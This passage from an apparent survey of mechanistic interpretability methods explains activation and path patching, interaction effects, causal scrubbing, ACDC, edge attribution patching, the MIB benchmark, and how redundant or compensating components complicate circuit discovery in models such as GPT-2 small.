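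Since Ψ includes the final measurement, the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose M and the rest of the stream each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at −4. On the logit scale, the PIE and NIE are both 2 and INT is 0. If only two tokens are possible, the probability of the correct token rises from 0.02 to 0.12 with one change and to 0.50 with both. The PIE is then 0.10, the NIE is 0.38 and INT is 0.28. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, partly because components add to it almost linearly, whereas their effect on a probability depends heavily on the starting point.

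### How often noising and denoising disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.996 between the NIE and PIE on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, so both directions ranked the components almost identically. The correlation was only 0.509 on the indirect object task with changed names, and as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

The results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompt. For the indirect object task, the changed-name prompts kept the template but replaced all the names, so that no name occurred twice. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a symmetric replacement of tokens instead, INT nearly vanished and the two rankings almost matched. But noising then ranked all four induction heads outside the top 26, even though one of them had ranked second with the changed names. A corruption that makes the two methods agree can therefore also hide part of the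 circuit.

Some corruptions make the average interaction zero regardless of curvature. Suppose the corrupted prompt swaps which of two names occurs twice, so that the right and wrong answers switch, and the dataset contains every pair in both directions. Exchanging x and x′ leaves the formula for INT unchanged, but the logit difference changes sign because the other name is now correct. The interaction for each pair is therefore exactly minus that of its reverse, and the average is zero even if interactions on individual prompts are large. Something similar may contribute to the near-perfect correlation for subject-verb agreement, if the corrupted sentences swap singular and plural subjects.

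Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured interactions in 129 compiled Tracr programs and found almost none in 99 of them. Testing a circuit-finding method on most of these programs would therefore reveal little of the difference between noising and denoising that appears in trained models.

### Several components at once

Interactions between components also mean that their separate noising effects needn't add up. For two components A and B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction as

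xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅),

where Y(A) is the output of the clean run with A noised, Y(A, B) the output with both noised, and Y(∅) the output with neither. Noising both then lowers the output by NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B). In the "both needed" version, each NIE is 1 and the cross-interaction is −1, so the joint effect is 1. In the "either suffices" version, each NIE is 0 and the cross-interaction is 1, so the joint effect is again 1. The signs are the reverse of those for INT, because xINT measures how A's effect changes when B is corrupted, while INT measures how it changes when the rest is clean.

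Their theorem extends this to any number of components. The effect of noising a set is the sum of the individual NIEs plus one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have about 67 million cross-interactions, too many to measure individually.

Even a single cross-interaction can change how a circuit is interpreted. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than year task, replacing the outputs of MLPs with their averages over the corrupted prompts. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. With noising instead of mean ablation, the cross-interaction was 0.194. The original account of this circuit describes the early MLPs mostly as a chain in which each relies on those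 before it. In a pure chain, removing one MLP would make the next less useful, so the cross-interaction would be negative. The positive value suggests that the functions of these two MLPs overlap.

Whole groups of heads can interact in the same way. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of indirect object prompts, the logit difference fell by 3.68. When they noised only the 26 circuit heads, it fell by 4.75. Noising all the heads lowered it less on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual prompts don't explain the result.

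The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is noised. Noising these heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 in the first case and raises it by 1.08 in the second. A faithfulness test measures only the first effect, so its result doesn't carry over to a model in which the circuit has failed.

### The heads of the indirect object circuit

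The results for individual heads also differ between the two directions on the same 1,000 pairs. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero, and the ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
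| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

The clean output of a name mover such as L9H9 promotes "Mary", so it raises the logit difference even in a corrupted run. Removing that output from a clean run has a much smaller effect because other heads still promote the name. Noising L9H6, another name mover, even improves the result, so a researcher who kept only the heads with the highest NIE would discard it.

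L8H6 shows the opposite pattern. In a clean run, its signal steers the name movers away from "John", and removing it lowers the logit difference by 1.214. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring the signal in that run does almost nothing. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads supply information to the S-inhibition heads and depend on the rest of the circuit in the same way. All nine of these heads are in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 by PIE.

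Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue from such patterns that INT contains information about what a head does. The signs mostly follow the functional groups, but only five of the eight backup name movers have a negative INT, and L9H7 has a clearly positive one. The PIE also varies widely between prompts, with a standard deviation larger than its average for 22 of the 26 heads. This circuit is also an unusually favourable case, because Wang and colleagues had already established the groups by ablating heads in combination. In a less modular circuit, an interaction could mix several relationships that nobody has separated.

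INT also doesn't show which other components a head interacts with. The induction heads and the negative name movers all have a positive INT, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. The cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head, so the effect of each is smaller without the other. It is positive for all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover. Negative name movers do harm, and noising the S-inhibition head L8H6 halves the harm from L10H7, changing its NIE from −1.25 to −0.62.

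### Why neither ranking is the right one

The PIE is the effect of a component's clean value when everything else is corrupted, and the NIE is its effect when everything else is clean, so neither measures a fixed importance of the component itself. The NIE is the relevant figure for predicting what happens if someone disables a single head in normal use. The PIE is more useful for finding heads whose output can promote the answer without help from the others. A circuit is supposed to include both the heads that promote the name and the heads that direct them, and ranking heads by either effect alone misses some of these.

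Subtracting the interaction (INT) from the NIE only gives the PIE, which has its own omissions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting INT as a diagnostic. A large positive or negative value indicates that a claim about the component depends on the state of the rest of the network.

Using both rankings would still miss some heads. L11H2, one of the backup name movers, is 142nd by PIE and 141st by NIE because it favours the wrong name in both kinds of run. Once the three name movers are noised, its effect changes from −0.36 to +0.24, so it then helps the model find the right name. A negative INT doesn't reliably identify such backups either. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 all have a negative INT, but their effects hardly change when the name movers are noised. Finding L11H2's second role requires noising three particular heads together, and GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible groups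 of three. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that grouping heads by their interactions could narrow this search, though it wouldn't replace it.

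## Interventions on edges and paths

The indirect object circuit includes 26 heads and the connections between them, such as the one from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. Patching an S-inhibition head can't test that connection, because the new output reaches every later component that reads the residual stream. To test it, a researcher has to change only what the name movers receive from the S-inhibition heads.

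### Changing what one receiver gets

Patching a node gives all its receivers the new value, while patching an edge gives one receiver the sender's value from the other prompt and leaves the rest with the original. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes each edge as carrying either a clean or a corrupted message, so a circuit is the set of edges that keep their clean messages.

The earlier residual stream example has an embedding e = 1, an attention output a := 2e, an MLP output m := ReLU(e + a − 2) and a final output y := e + a + m. The corrupted input is e = 0, which gives a = 0.

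| Intervention on the clean run | m | y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Patch the node a | 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| Patch the edge from a to m | 0 | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 |
| Patch the edge from a to y | 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |

No do-operation on a can produce the third run, in which m is computed with a = 0 and y with a = 2. In the SCM, patching the edge from a to m is a soft intervention on m. It changes the equation for m to ReLU(e + 0 − 2) and leaves the equations for a and y unchanged.

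Patching an edge into a node m changes the value of m, and the new value reaches every node that takes m as input. Edge patching therefore measures a path-specific effect, the combined effect along all paths that use that edge.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure how one head acts on another. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, count four forward passes for each edge:

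1. Run the network on the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store the sender's output.
3. Run it on the clean prompt with the sender's corrupted output. Hold the components between sender and receiver at their clean values, and record what the receiver computes.
4. Run it on the clean prompt again, overwrite the receiver with the recorded value, let the later components respond, and read off the output.

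Holding the intermediate components fixed in step 3 keeps the change from reaching the receiver indirectly through them. In step 4 the sender has its clean value again, so its other receivers get that value. In the example, step 3 gives m = 0 and step 4 gives y = 3.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the graph as a tree: wherever a node has several receivers, they copy it, along with everything upstream, so that each receiver has a copy of its own. Every path then starts from its own copy of the input. For the example, the tree is

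y = e₁ + 2e₂ + ReLU(e₃ + 2e₄ − 2).

Setting only e₄ to 0 changes the path from the input through a and m, and gives an output of 3. Setting both e₂ and e₄ to 0 is the same as patching the node a, and gives 1. Changing the four copies one at a time lowers the output by 1, 2, 1 and 1, a total of 5, but changing all four together lowers it by only 4, because the paths through e₃ and e₄ meet in the same ReLU and their effects interact.

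The number of paths grows much faster than the number of edges. With whole attention layers as nodes, GPT-2 small has 325 edges at one token position but 2²⁴ paths, about 16.8 million, since a path can include or skip each of the 24 blocks. A program doesn't need to build the full tree of paths, because copies of a node with the same inputs have the same value.

To test a hypothesis, the researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter and gives all the others the corrupted input. If the list is complete, the output stays the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average the size of the change in output over many pairs of inputs, then divide this by the average change when every path gets the corrupted input. One minus this ratio is the proportion explained.

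They applied the test to induction, which means continuing "A B … A" with "B", in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. In the standard account, a previous-token head records at "B" that "A" came before it, and an induction head at the second "A" finds this record and copies "B". This account describes a real mechanism, but its paths explained only 28.2% of what the two induction heads contributed on ordinary text. Adding paths that carry the same tokens through other first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6%, and letting the heads match the last three tokens raised it to 55.2%. One induction head also seemed to promote tokens simply because they had appeared before, and adding the paths for this effect raised the figure to 73.5%.

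### The recanting witness

In medicine or economics, experiments often can't determine a path-specific effect because of a recanting witness, a problem Avin, Shpitser and Pearl identified in 2005. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the recanting witness as a variable that lies both on the path of interest and on a route around the mediator.

The smallest example has four nodes. X affects the witness W, W affects M, and both W and M affect Y. Suppose we want the effect of changing X from 0 to 1 along only the path X → W → M → Y. M must then receive the value W has when X = 1, while Y must directly receive the value W has when X = 0.

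Let M := W, and let Y be 1 if M and W differ and 0 if they agree. W also depends on a fair coin U that nobody can see, in one of two ways:

- In the "reversing" version, W equals X if the coin shows heads and 1 − X if it shows tails.
- In the "ignoring" version, W is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, whatever X is.

In both versions, W is 1 half the time at either setting of X, M always equals W, and Y is always 0. Experiments that set W or M can't distinguish the versions either, because the equations for M and Y are the same in both. But the path-specific effects differ. In the reversing version, W takes opposite values under X = 0 and X = 1 for each coin toss, so Y becomes 1. In the ignoring version, the two values are the same, so Y stays 0. The path-specific effect depends on how W would respond to both settings of X for the same toss, but we can observe only one of these responses per toss.

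The residual stream creates this structure around every component. The stream entering a block also continues past it, so the stream is W, the block is M, and the final output is Y. For an attention head, the other heads in its layer are further routes around it.

In a network, however, the researcher can store W from a run on each input, then pass one value to M and the other to Y. This lets the researcher compute the effect, even though it remains unidentifiable from ordinary experiments on W and M.

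### States that no prompt produces

Patching a node combines activations from two prompts. Patching an edge also gives one variable two values in the same run. No prompt can produce this state, which is possible in the tree of copies but not in the original SCM.

In the reversing version, the path through M has an effect of 1, yet Y is 0 on every input. The experiment correctly shows that Y compares M with W, but it would be wrong to conclude that this path ever changes the network's output in normal use.

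Unnatural states are still necessary to answer some questions, such as whether the output of the running example needs both units. An edge intervention gives good evidence about how a receiver would use its inputs if they varied separately. A claim about why the network gave a particular answer needs more evidence, including results from a contrast prompt that changes only the information in question.

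Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate why the choice of contrast matters, using prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 small completes with a number 88.1% of the time. When they added noise to the input of the paths through head L5H6, the figure fell to 82.5%. When they replaced the number with a different one, it was 88.0%. They suspect that this head helps the model recognise that the previous token is a number, regardless of which one. Such heads are therefore included in the circuit when the contrast is noise but not when it is another number. They add that without a known correct answer, nobody can say conclusively which result better reflects the mechanism.

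### Causal scrubbing

Path patching tests where information travels, but not what the information is. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests both. The hypothesis is a simplified graph that says which components matter and which feature of the input each one carries. The test works backwards from the output:

1. For each component that supposedly matters, choose a random prompt that agrees with the original on the claimed feature.
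2. For each component that supposedly doesn't matter, choose any random prompt.
3. Repeat this for the inputs of each component that matters, so that each copy in the tree gets its own prompt.
4. Run the tree and compare its average performance with the original network's.

For example, let X be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, let A := X, and let Y be 1 if A is odd and 0 otherwise. If the hypothesis is that A matters only through whether X is odd, the test may replace A = 3 with 1 or 3, and Y never changes. If the hypothesis is that A matters only through whether X is at least 2, the test may replace 3 with 2 or 3, and Y changes half the time. The hypothesis that the exact value of X matters allows each value to be replaced only with itself, so it passes trivially. A pass is therefore stronger evidence when the hypothesis allows many replacements.

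Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as the special case of causal scrubbing that doesn't specify what information a component carries. It takes less compute because each test needs only two inputs, while causal scrubbing usually needs more. They recommend measuring the difference on each prompt before averaging, so that improvements on some prompts don't cancel damage on others.

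### ACDC

These tests require someone to propose a circuit. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), from the 2023 paper *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, searches for one by removing edges. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the procedure:

1. Start at the output and work backwards through the graph.
2. Patch each incoming edge with its corrupted value and measure the change in a chosen metric.
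3. If the change is smaller than a threshold τ, remove the edge. Otherwise keep it and examine the edges that lead into its sender.

The edges that remain form the circuit. The search skips components that have lost all their outgoing edges, but it still takes a forward pass for every edge it tests. The edge graph described earlier for GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

ACDC is greedy, so it never restores an edge it has removed. In the "either suffices" network, patching the edge from A to Y leaves Y at 1, so ACDC removes that edge. Patching the edge from B to Y then changes Y to 0, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC tested the edge from B first, it would remove that edge and keep the one from A.

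### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges at once. If S is the sender's output and L is the metric, the estimated change is

(S(x′) − S(x)) · g,

where g is the gradient of L with respect to the receiver's input, in other words how quickly L changes as that input changes. This takes two forward passes for the two values of S and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients.

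The estimate assumes that L changes in a straight line. Suppose Y := min(1, A) and the patch changes A from 2 to 0. The true change in Y is −1, but the estimate is 0 because the function is flat at A = 2. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean values. At A = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 0.4, by the change in A, −2, gives an estimate of −0.8. More steps would bring it closer to −1.

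EAP-IG has two versions. EAP-IG-inputs moves the input embeddings gradually from corrupted to clean, while EAP-IG-activations moves the activations at each layer. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, recommends EAP-IG as the default.

| Method | Approximate cost for one pair of prompts |
|---|---|
| Path patching | 4 forward passes per edge, 2 of them reusable |
| Exact edge patching | 1 forward pass per edge |
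| ACDC | 1 forward pass per edge tested |
| EAP | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass in total |
| EAP-IG-inputs | Proportional to the number of steps, often 5 |
| EAP-IG-activations | Proportional to steps times layers, or 60 for GPT-2 small with 5 steps |

However, EAP-IG-inputs doesn't always approximate the effect of patching one edge. In the running example, moving X from 0 to 1 moves A and B together. In the "both needed" version, the gradient with respect to A is 0 for the first half of the move and 1 for the second. In the "either suffices" version, it is 1 and then 0. The average is 1/2 in both, so the edge from A gets the same score in both networks. Exact noising gives that edge an effect of 1 in the "both needed" version and 0 in the "either suffices" version.

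The score of 1/2 is the midpoint of the NIE and PIE here. This helps researchers find components, because both A and B receive credit even when one can replace the other. But the score doesn't measure the damage that removing the edge would cause.

### The MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with a track for locating circuits. It uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Each prompt has a fixed contrast prompt. If m(C) is the average logit difference when only circuit C keeps its clean values, the faithfulness of C is

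f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the full network and ∅ the network with everything ablated. Each method supplies circuits of increasing size, up to the full network. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against the proportion of edges kept. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. High CPR and low CMD are better.

A curve at 0.5 for half the range and 1.5 for the other half would have a CPR of 1, the same as a perfect match, but a CMD of 0.5. CPR is also higher for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

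EAP-IG-inputs did best on average among the original baselines. Exact edge patching was excellent for indirect objects in GPT-2 small but poor in Qwen-2.5. On a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, it scored 0.28 for picking out the right edges, while random scores got 0.44. They suggest two reasons. Exact patching takes so much compute that they had to use fewer examples, and testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. EAP-IG's midpoint property may also help explain why an approximation can beat the exact calculation.

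Three teams submitted methods for this track in a 2025 shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores of EAP and both versions of EAP-IG with those of a trained pruning method. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept edges whose scores had the same sign across resampled data and replaced greedy selection with integer programming. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths. The table gives CMD followed by CPR on the private test set.

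| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.73 | 0.05 / 1.15 |
| Averaged scores (Mondorf and colleagues) | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Edge selection (Nikankin and colleagues) | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
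| Whole paths (Brunello and colleagues) | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | 0.54 / 0.45 |

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains over EAP-IG-inputs for these three combinations, mostly in CPR, where the average rose from 1.59 to 1.83. CMD was already close to zero. Baseline figures vary between papers, but the CPR scores that Arad and colleagues list for EAP-IG-inputs match those Mondorf and colleagues give for the public test set.

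A CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 can't describe the same circuits, because a curve with an area of 2.43 under it must be, on average, at least 1.43 away from the line at 1. Presumably the circuits for CPR contain the edges with the highest positive scores, while those for CMD also include edges with strongly negative scores. A method can therefore score well on both metrics even if no single circuit it finds does well on both.

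The scores also give little weight to small circuits, because half of the range consists of circuits with at least half of all edges. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that a random ordering gets a CPR of about 0.25 in that half because the circuit eventually includes every edge.

The ranking can look very different when circuits are held to a fixed small size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC with EAP-IG on another task. In the four larger models it tested, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to be faithful. The MIB baselines don't include ACDC, so EAP-IG's good average scores on MIB don't show that it is better than ACDC at finding compact circuits.

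The most recent methods learn their scores by training. *Matryoshka attribution*, from September 2026, reports significantly better results on MIB than all the baselines it tested, for both nodes and edges. A month later, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduced JuntaLearner, which patches groups of components together and learns which groups matter. In a node-level comparison on MIB's public test set, JuntaLearner did better on CMD than the circuits released with *Matryoshka attribution*. It also did better on two new measures: how much performance the model loses when the circuit is patched, and how far that loss exceeds the damage to other tasks. Both papers tested their own methods, so their results don't establish which is best.

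### Scoring whole paths

A correct list of edges does not always determine which paths have an effect. If edges lead from A and B into M and from M to C and D, the circuit contains four paths through M, but perhaps only A → M → C and B → M → D have any effect.

Brunello and colleagues' method, Isolating Path Effects (IPE), follows one path at a time. It calculates how much the first component's output changes, recomputes the next component with that change added to its original input, and passes on only the resulting difference. In the residual stream example, changing e from 1 to 0 changes a by −2. Adding −2 to the MLP's original input changes m from 1 to 0, and subtracting this difference from the output gives 3. The tree of copies gives the same answer, but IPE recomputes only the components on the path.

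To avoid testing every path, IPE starts at the logits and extends a partial path backwards only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a longer path never has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. But two extensions of the same partial path could have effects of 1 and −1, which cancel, and the search would then discard both.

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, IPE recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the hand-built circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. Brunello and colleagues suspect that IPE scored low on Qwen-2.5 because its search found too few edges in a deeper model. MIB also accepts only node and edge scores, so they had to sum the scores of all paths through each edge, which discards the information that distinguishes a path from its edges.

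Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, instead split each MLP's output into separate contributions. For an attention output u and the rest of the stream v, they write

mlp(u + v) = mlp(u) + mlp(v) + correction.

They then use ACDC to find circuits for small batches of text and keep the paths that appear for the original text but not for altered versions without the skill being studied. Removing all the paths for a skill such as induction at once changed the predicted token in almost all samples, while removing 500 random paths had no comparable effect.

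It is less clear that the decomposition isolates what each path does in the network. If the MLP is a single ReLU applied to the sum of u = 2 and v = −1, its output is 1, which the formula splits into 2 from u, 0 from v and a correction of −1. Removing u's contribution and keeping the correction leaves −1, but the real MLP without u would output ReLU(−1) = 0. The correction contains the interaction between the two inputs, so it can't stay fixed when one is removed.

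Some studies rank paths but intervene only on nodes. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) identifies the paths that carry the most flow in an image model, then adds noise to the components on them. The noise makes the model's predictions much worse, and a matched random control has a far smaller effect. This is evidence that the components matter, but the noise also travels along every other path that leaves them. Showing that the chosen paths carry the effect would require changing only the messages along those paths.

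## Redundant components and the uniqueness of circuits

Most of the methods described so far test one component, edge or path at a time. This works badly when several components can do the same job. In the "either suffices" network with X = 1, Y changes only if both A and B are set to 0, so testing A and B separately identifies neither as a cause, even though Y depends only on A and B. Redundancy also makes it unclear which circuit is right, because a circuit containing only A reproduces the behaviour as well as one containing only B.

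### The but-for test

Ablation and patching rely on the but-for test, under which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this test to David Hume in 1748 and its modern form to David Lewis in 1973. One well-known exception is overdetermination, in which several causes operate at once and each is sufficient. For example, if Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and also without Billy's, so by the but-for test neither of them broke it.

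If Suzy's rock arrives first, this is a case of preemption. Her throw broke the bottle, yet the but-for test fails again because Billy's rock would have broken it anyway.

The "either suffices" network is a case of overdetermination. To get preemption, we can make B respond to A:

- A := X
- B := ReLU(X − A)
- Y := min(1, A + B)

In this "backup" network, B stays at 0 as long as A copies the input, and B becomes 1 if someone disables A while X is 1. The table compares the three networks on X = 1.

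| Run with X = 1 | Both needed | Either suffices | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of A and B, no intervention | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Y, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y after do(A = 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y after do(B = 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y after do(A = 0, B = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y after do(A = 0), with B held at its original value | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Zero ablation, single or joint, can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption here. Nor can the interaction effect (INT), which is −1 for A in both networks. The last row distinguishes them because holding B at its original value stops B from compensating.

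### Actual causes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl turned this kind of test into a definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of what happened in one particular run. The definition has gone through several versions. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, use Halpern's version from 2015. A set of variables with certain values is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

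1. The variables had those values in the run, and the outcome occurred.
2. Changing the variables would have prevented the outcome, possibly while holding some other variables at the values they had in the run.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

In the "both needed" network, A = 1 and B = 1 are each an actual cause of Y = 1. In the "backup" network, A = 1 is an actual cause because Y becomes 0 if we set A to 0 and hold B at 0. B isn't a cause, since changing it to 1 leaves Y at 1. This agrees with the intuition that Suzy's rock broke the bottle.

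Under the 2015 version, neither unit in the "either suffices" network is an actual cause alone. If B is held at its original value of 1, Y stays at 1 even when A is changed to 0. The actual cause is the pair A = 1 and B = 1, and each unit is only part of it. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version allows a researcher, under certain conditions, to hold B at a value it did not have in the run. With B held at 0, changing A from 1 to 0 changes Y from 1 to 0, so A counts as a cause alone. B also counts as a cause alone by the same reasoning, so the two versions report different causes for the same equations.

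The definition has an odd consequence in other networks, where it can assign a cause to an output that never varies. McGrath and colleagues describe a pattern called erasure, in which a later component cancels an earlier one. In its simplest form, x := u, f := −x and y := x + f, so y is 0 on every input. If u is 1, then x = 1 is an actual cause of y = 0, because setting x to 0 while holding f at −1 would make y equal −1. Holding variables fixed does, however, reveal that two components cancel.

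Strobel and colleagues' program computes such causes automatically. It examines candidate sets in order of size. For each candidate, each other variable can either keep its original value or follow its equation, and the program calculates bounds on the network's output that cover all these possibilities. If no value within the bounds would change the prediction, the program discards all these possibilities. If every value would change it, the program has found a cause. Otherwise, it considers the two options for one of the variables separately and recalculates the bounds for each.

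Strobel and colleagues applied this to input features, such as a loan applicant's income and expenses, rather than to components inside the network. They assumed a known causal model of how the features affect one another. In 68.7% of their test cases, a prediction had more than one minimal cause. In a case study of a US food assistance programme, ignoring the dependencies between features more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious under their causal model.

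The program handled up to 28 variables within three minutes per case. Each variable can belong to the candidate, keep its original value or follow its equation, so 28 variables give 3²⁸ combinations (about 2.3 × 10¹³). The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would give about 5 × 10⁶⁸. The heads also output vectors, whereas the program requires binary variables. A researcher can still use the definition to check a proposed cause by hand, but the program could not search a whole transformer.

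### What single patches miss

Mueller argues that patching components one at a time systematically misses redundant causes. This happens even when the redundancy is imperfect. Suppose a unit applies the logistic function, which levels off near 1, to an input that starts at −2, and each of two neurons adds 6. With both neurons active, the output is almost exactly 1. Removing one lowers it by only about 0.02, while removing both lowers it by 0.88. A search that keeps only components whose individual effect is at least 0.05 would discard both.

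Mueller considers the "backup" case easier because simple ablation finds the first component, and ablating that component then reveals the second. This works only if the backup is imperfect. In the "backup" network above, ablating A has no effect, so simple ablation doesn't find the first component.

His main remedy is to test in both directions, by ablating components that are active and activating components that aren't. This works in the "either suffices" network, where denoising finds both units. In the "backup" network, denoising finds A but not B, because B is 0 on both inputs and patching it in either direction replaces 0 with 0. To find B, a researcher has to give it a value that neither input produces, or patch it after disabling A.

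Mueller also warns against assuming that if A affects B and B affects C, then A affects C. In his example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depends on the boulder and survival depends on ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. The erasure pattern has the same structure, since x affects f and f affects y, but changing x never changes y.

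A search that keeps only components with an effect on the final output may therefore omit the components that produce an intermediate step. Mueller found an example in the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues. One circuit in Pythia-70M continues numbered lists, predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. It contains a layer 3 feature for succession with no incoming edges. Mueller reran the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the logits. The new circuit included features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. It also included a feature for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the texts he used more than how the model counts.

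It is less certain how often transformers contain fully redundant causes. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the contributions of components with the same effect usually add up, so each can still be detected. The overlap that Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found between two early MLPs on the Greater-Than task fits this description, since each MLP also had a clear effect alone. The evidence for preemption is stronger than the evidence for simultaneous overdetermination.

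### Compensation in trained networks

The backup name movers in the indirect object circuit were the first well-known case of redundant components. Wang and colleagues suspected that they resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors redundancy.

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, which DeepMind trained without dropout. So dropout can't be necessary for compensation, although it may have contributed in GPT-2. They named the phenomenon the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

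They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated each attention layer and MLP in turn at the last token, using activations from 15 other prompts. They measured each later layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top-ranked token before and after the ablation. The compensatory effect is the sum of the changes in these later layers' direct effects. For example, if an attention layer contributes 2 to the logit and later layers add 1.4 more than usual after it is ablated, the logit falls by only 0.6.

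At middle layers, compensation by later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The direct effect predicted compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. The 92% measures how consistently compensation followed the size of the loss, not how much of the loss was restored.

The response came partly from a later attention layer that contributed more, and partly from late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the preferred token but now lowered it less. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 increased its contribution, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Attention accounted for most of the response after ablations in earlier layers, but at layer 23 almost all of it came from the MLPs. The 92% figure is therefore mostly evidence of weaker suppression, not of spare attention heads taking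 over.

Normalisation can produce a third kind of compensation without any change in the other components. In the earlier example of a stream with two entries, removing the large component raised the other components' contribution to the logit from 0.2 to 1, only because the divisor shrank. A researcher who recalculates the divisor after an ablation could mistake this increase for a backup.

Not every head labeled "backup" compensates in this way. L11H2 starts to help once the name movers are noised, but L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 seem to promote the name all the time, which is closer to overdetermination than to preemption.

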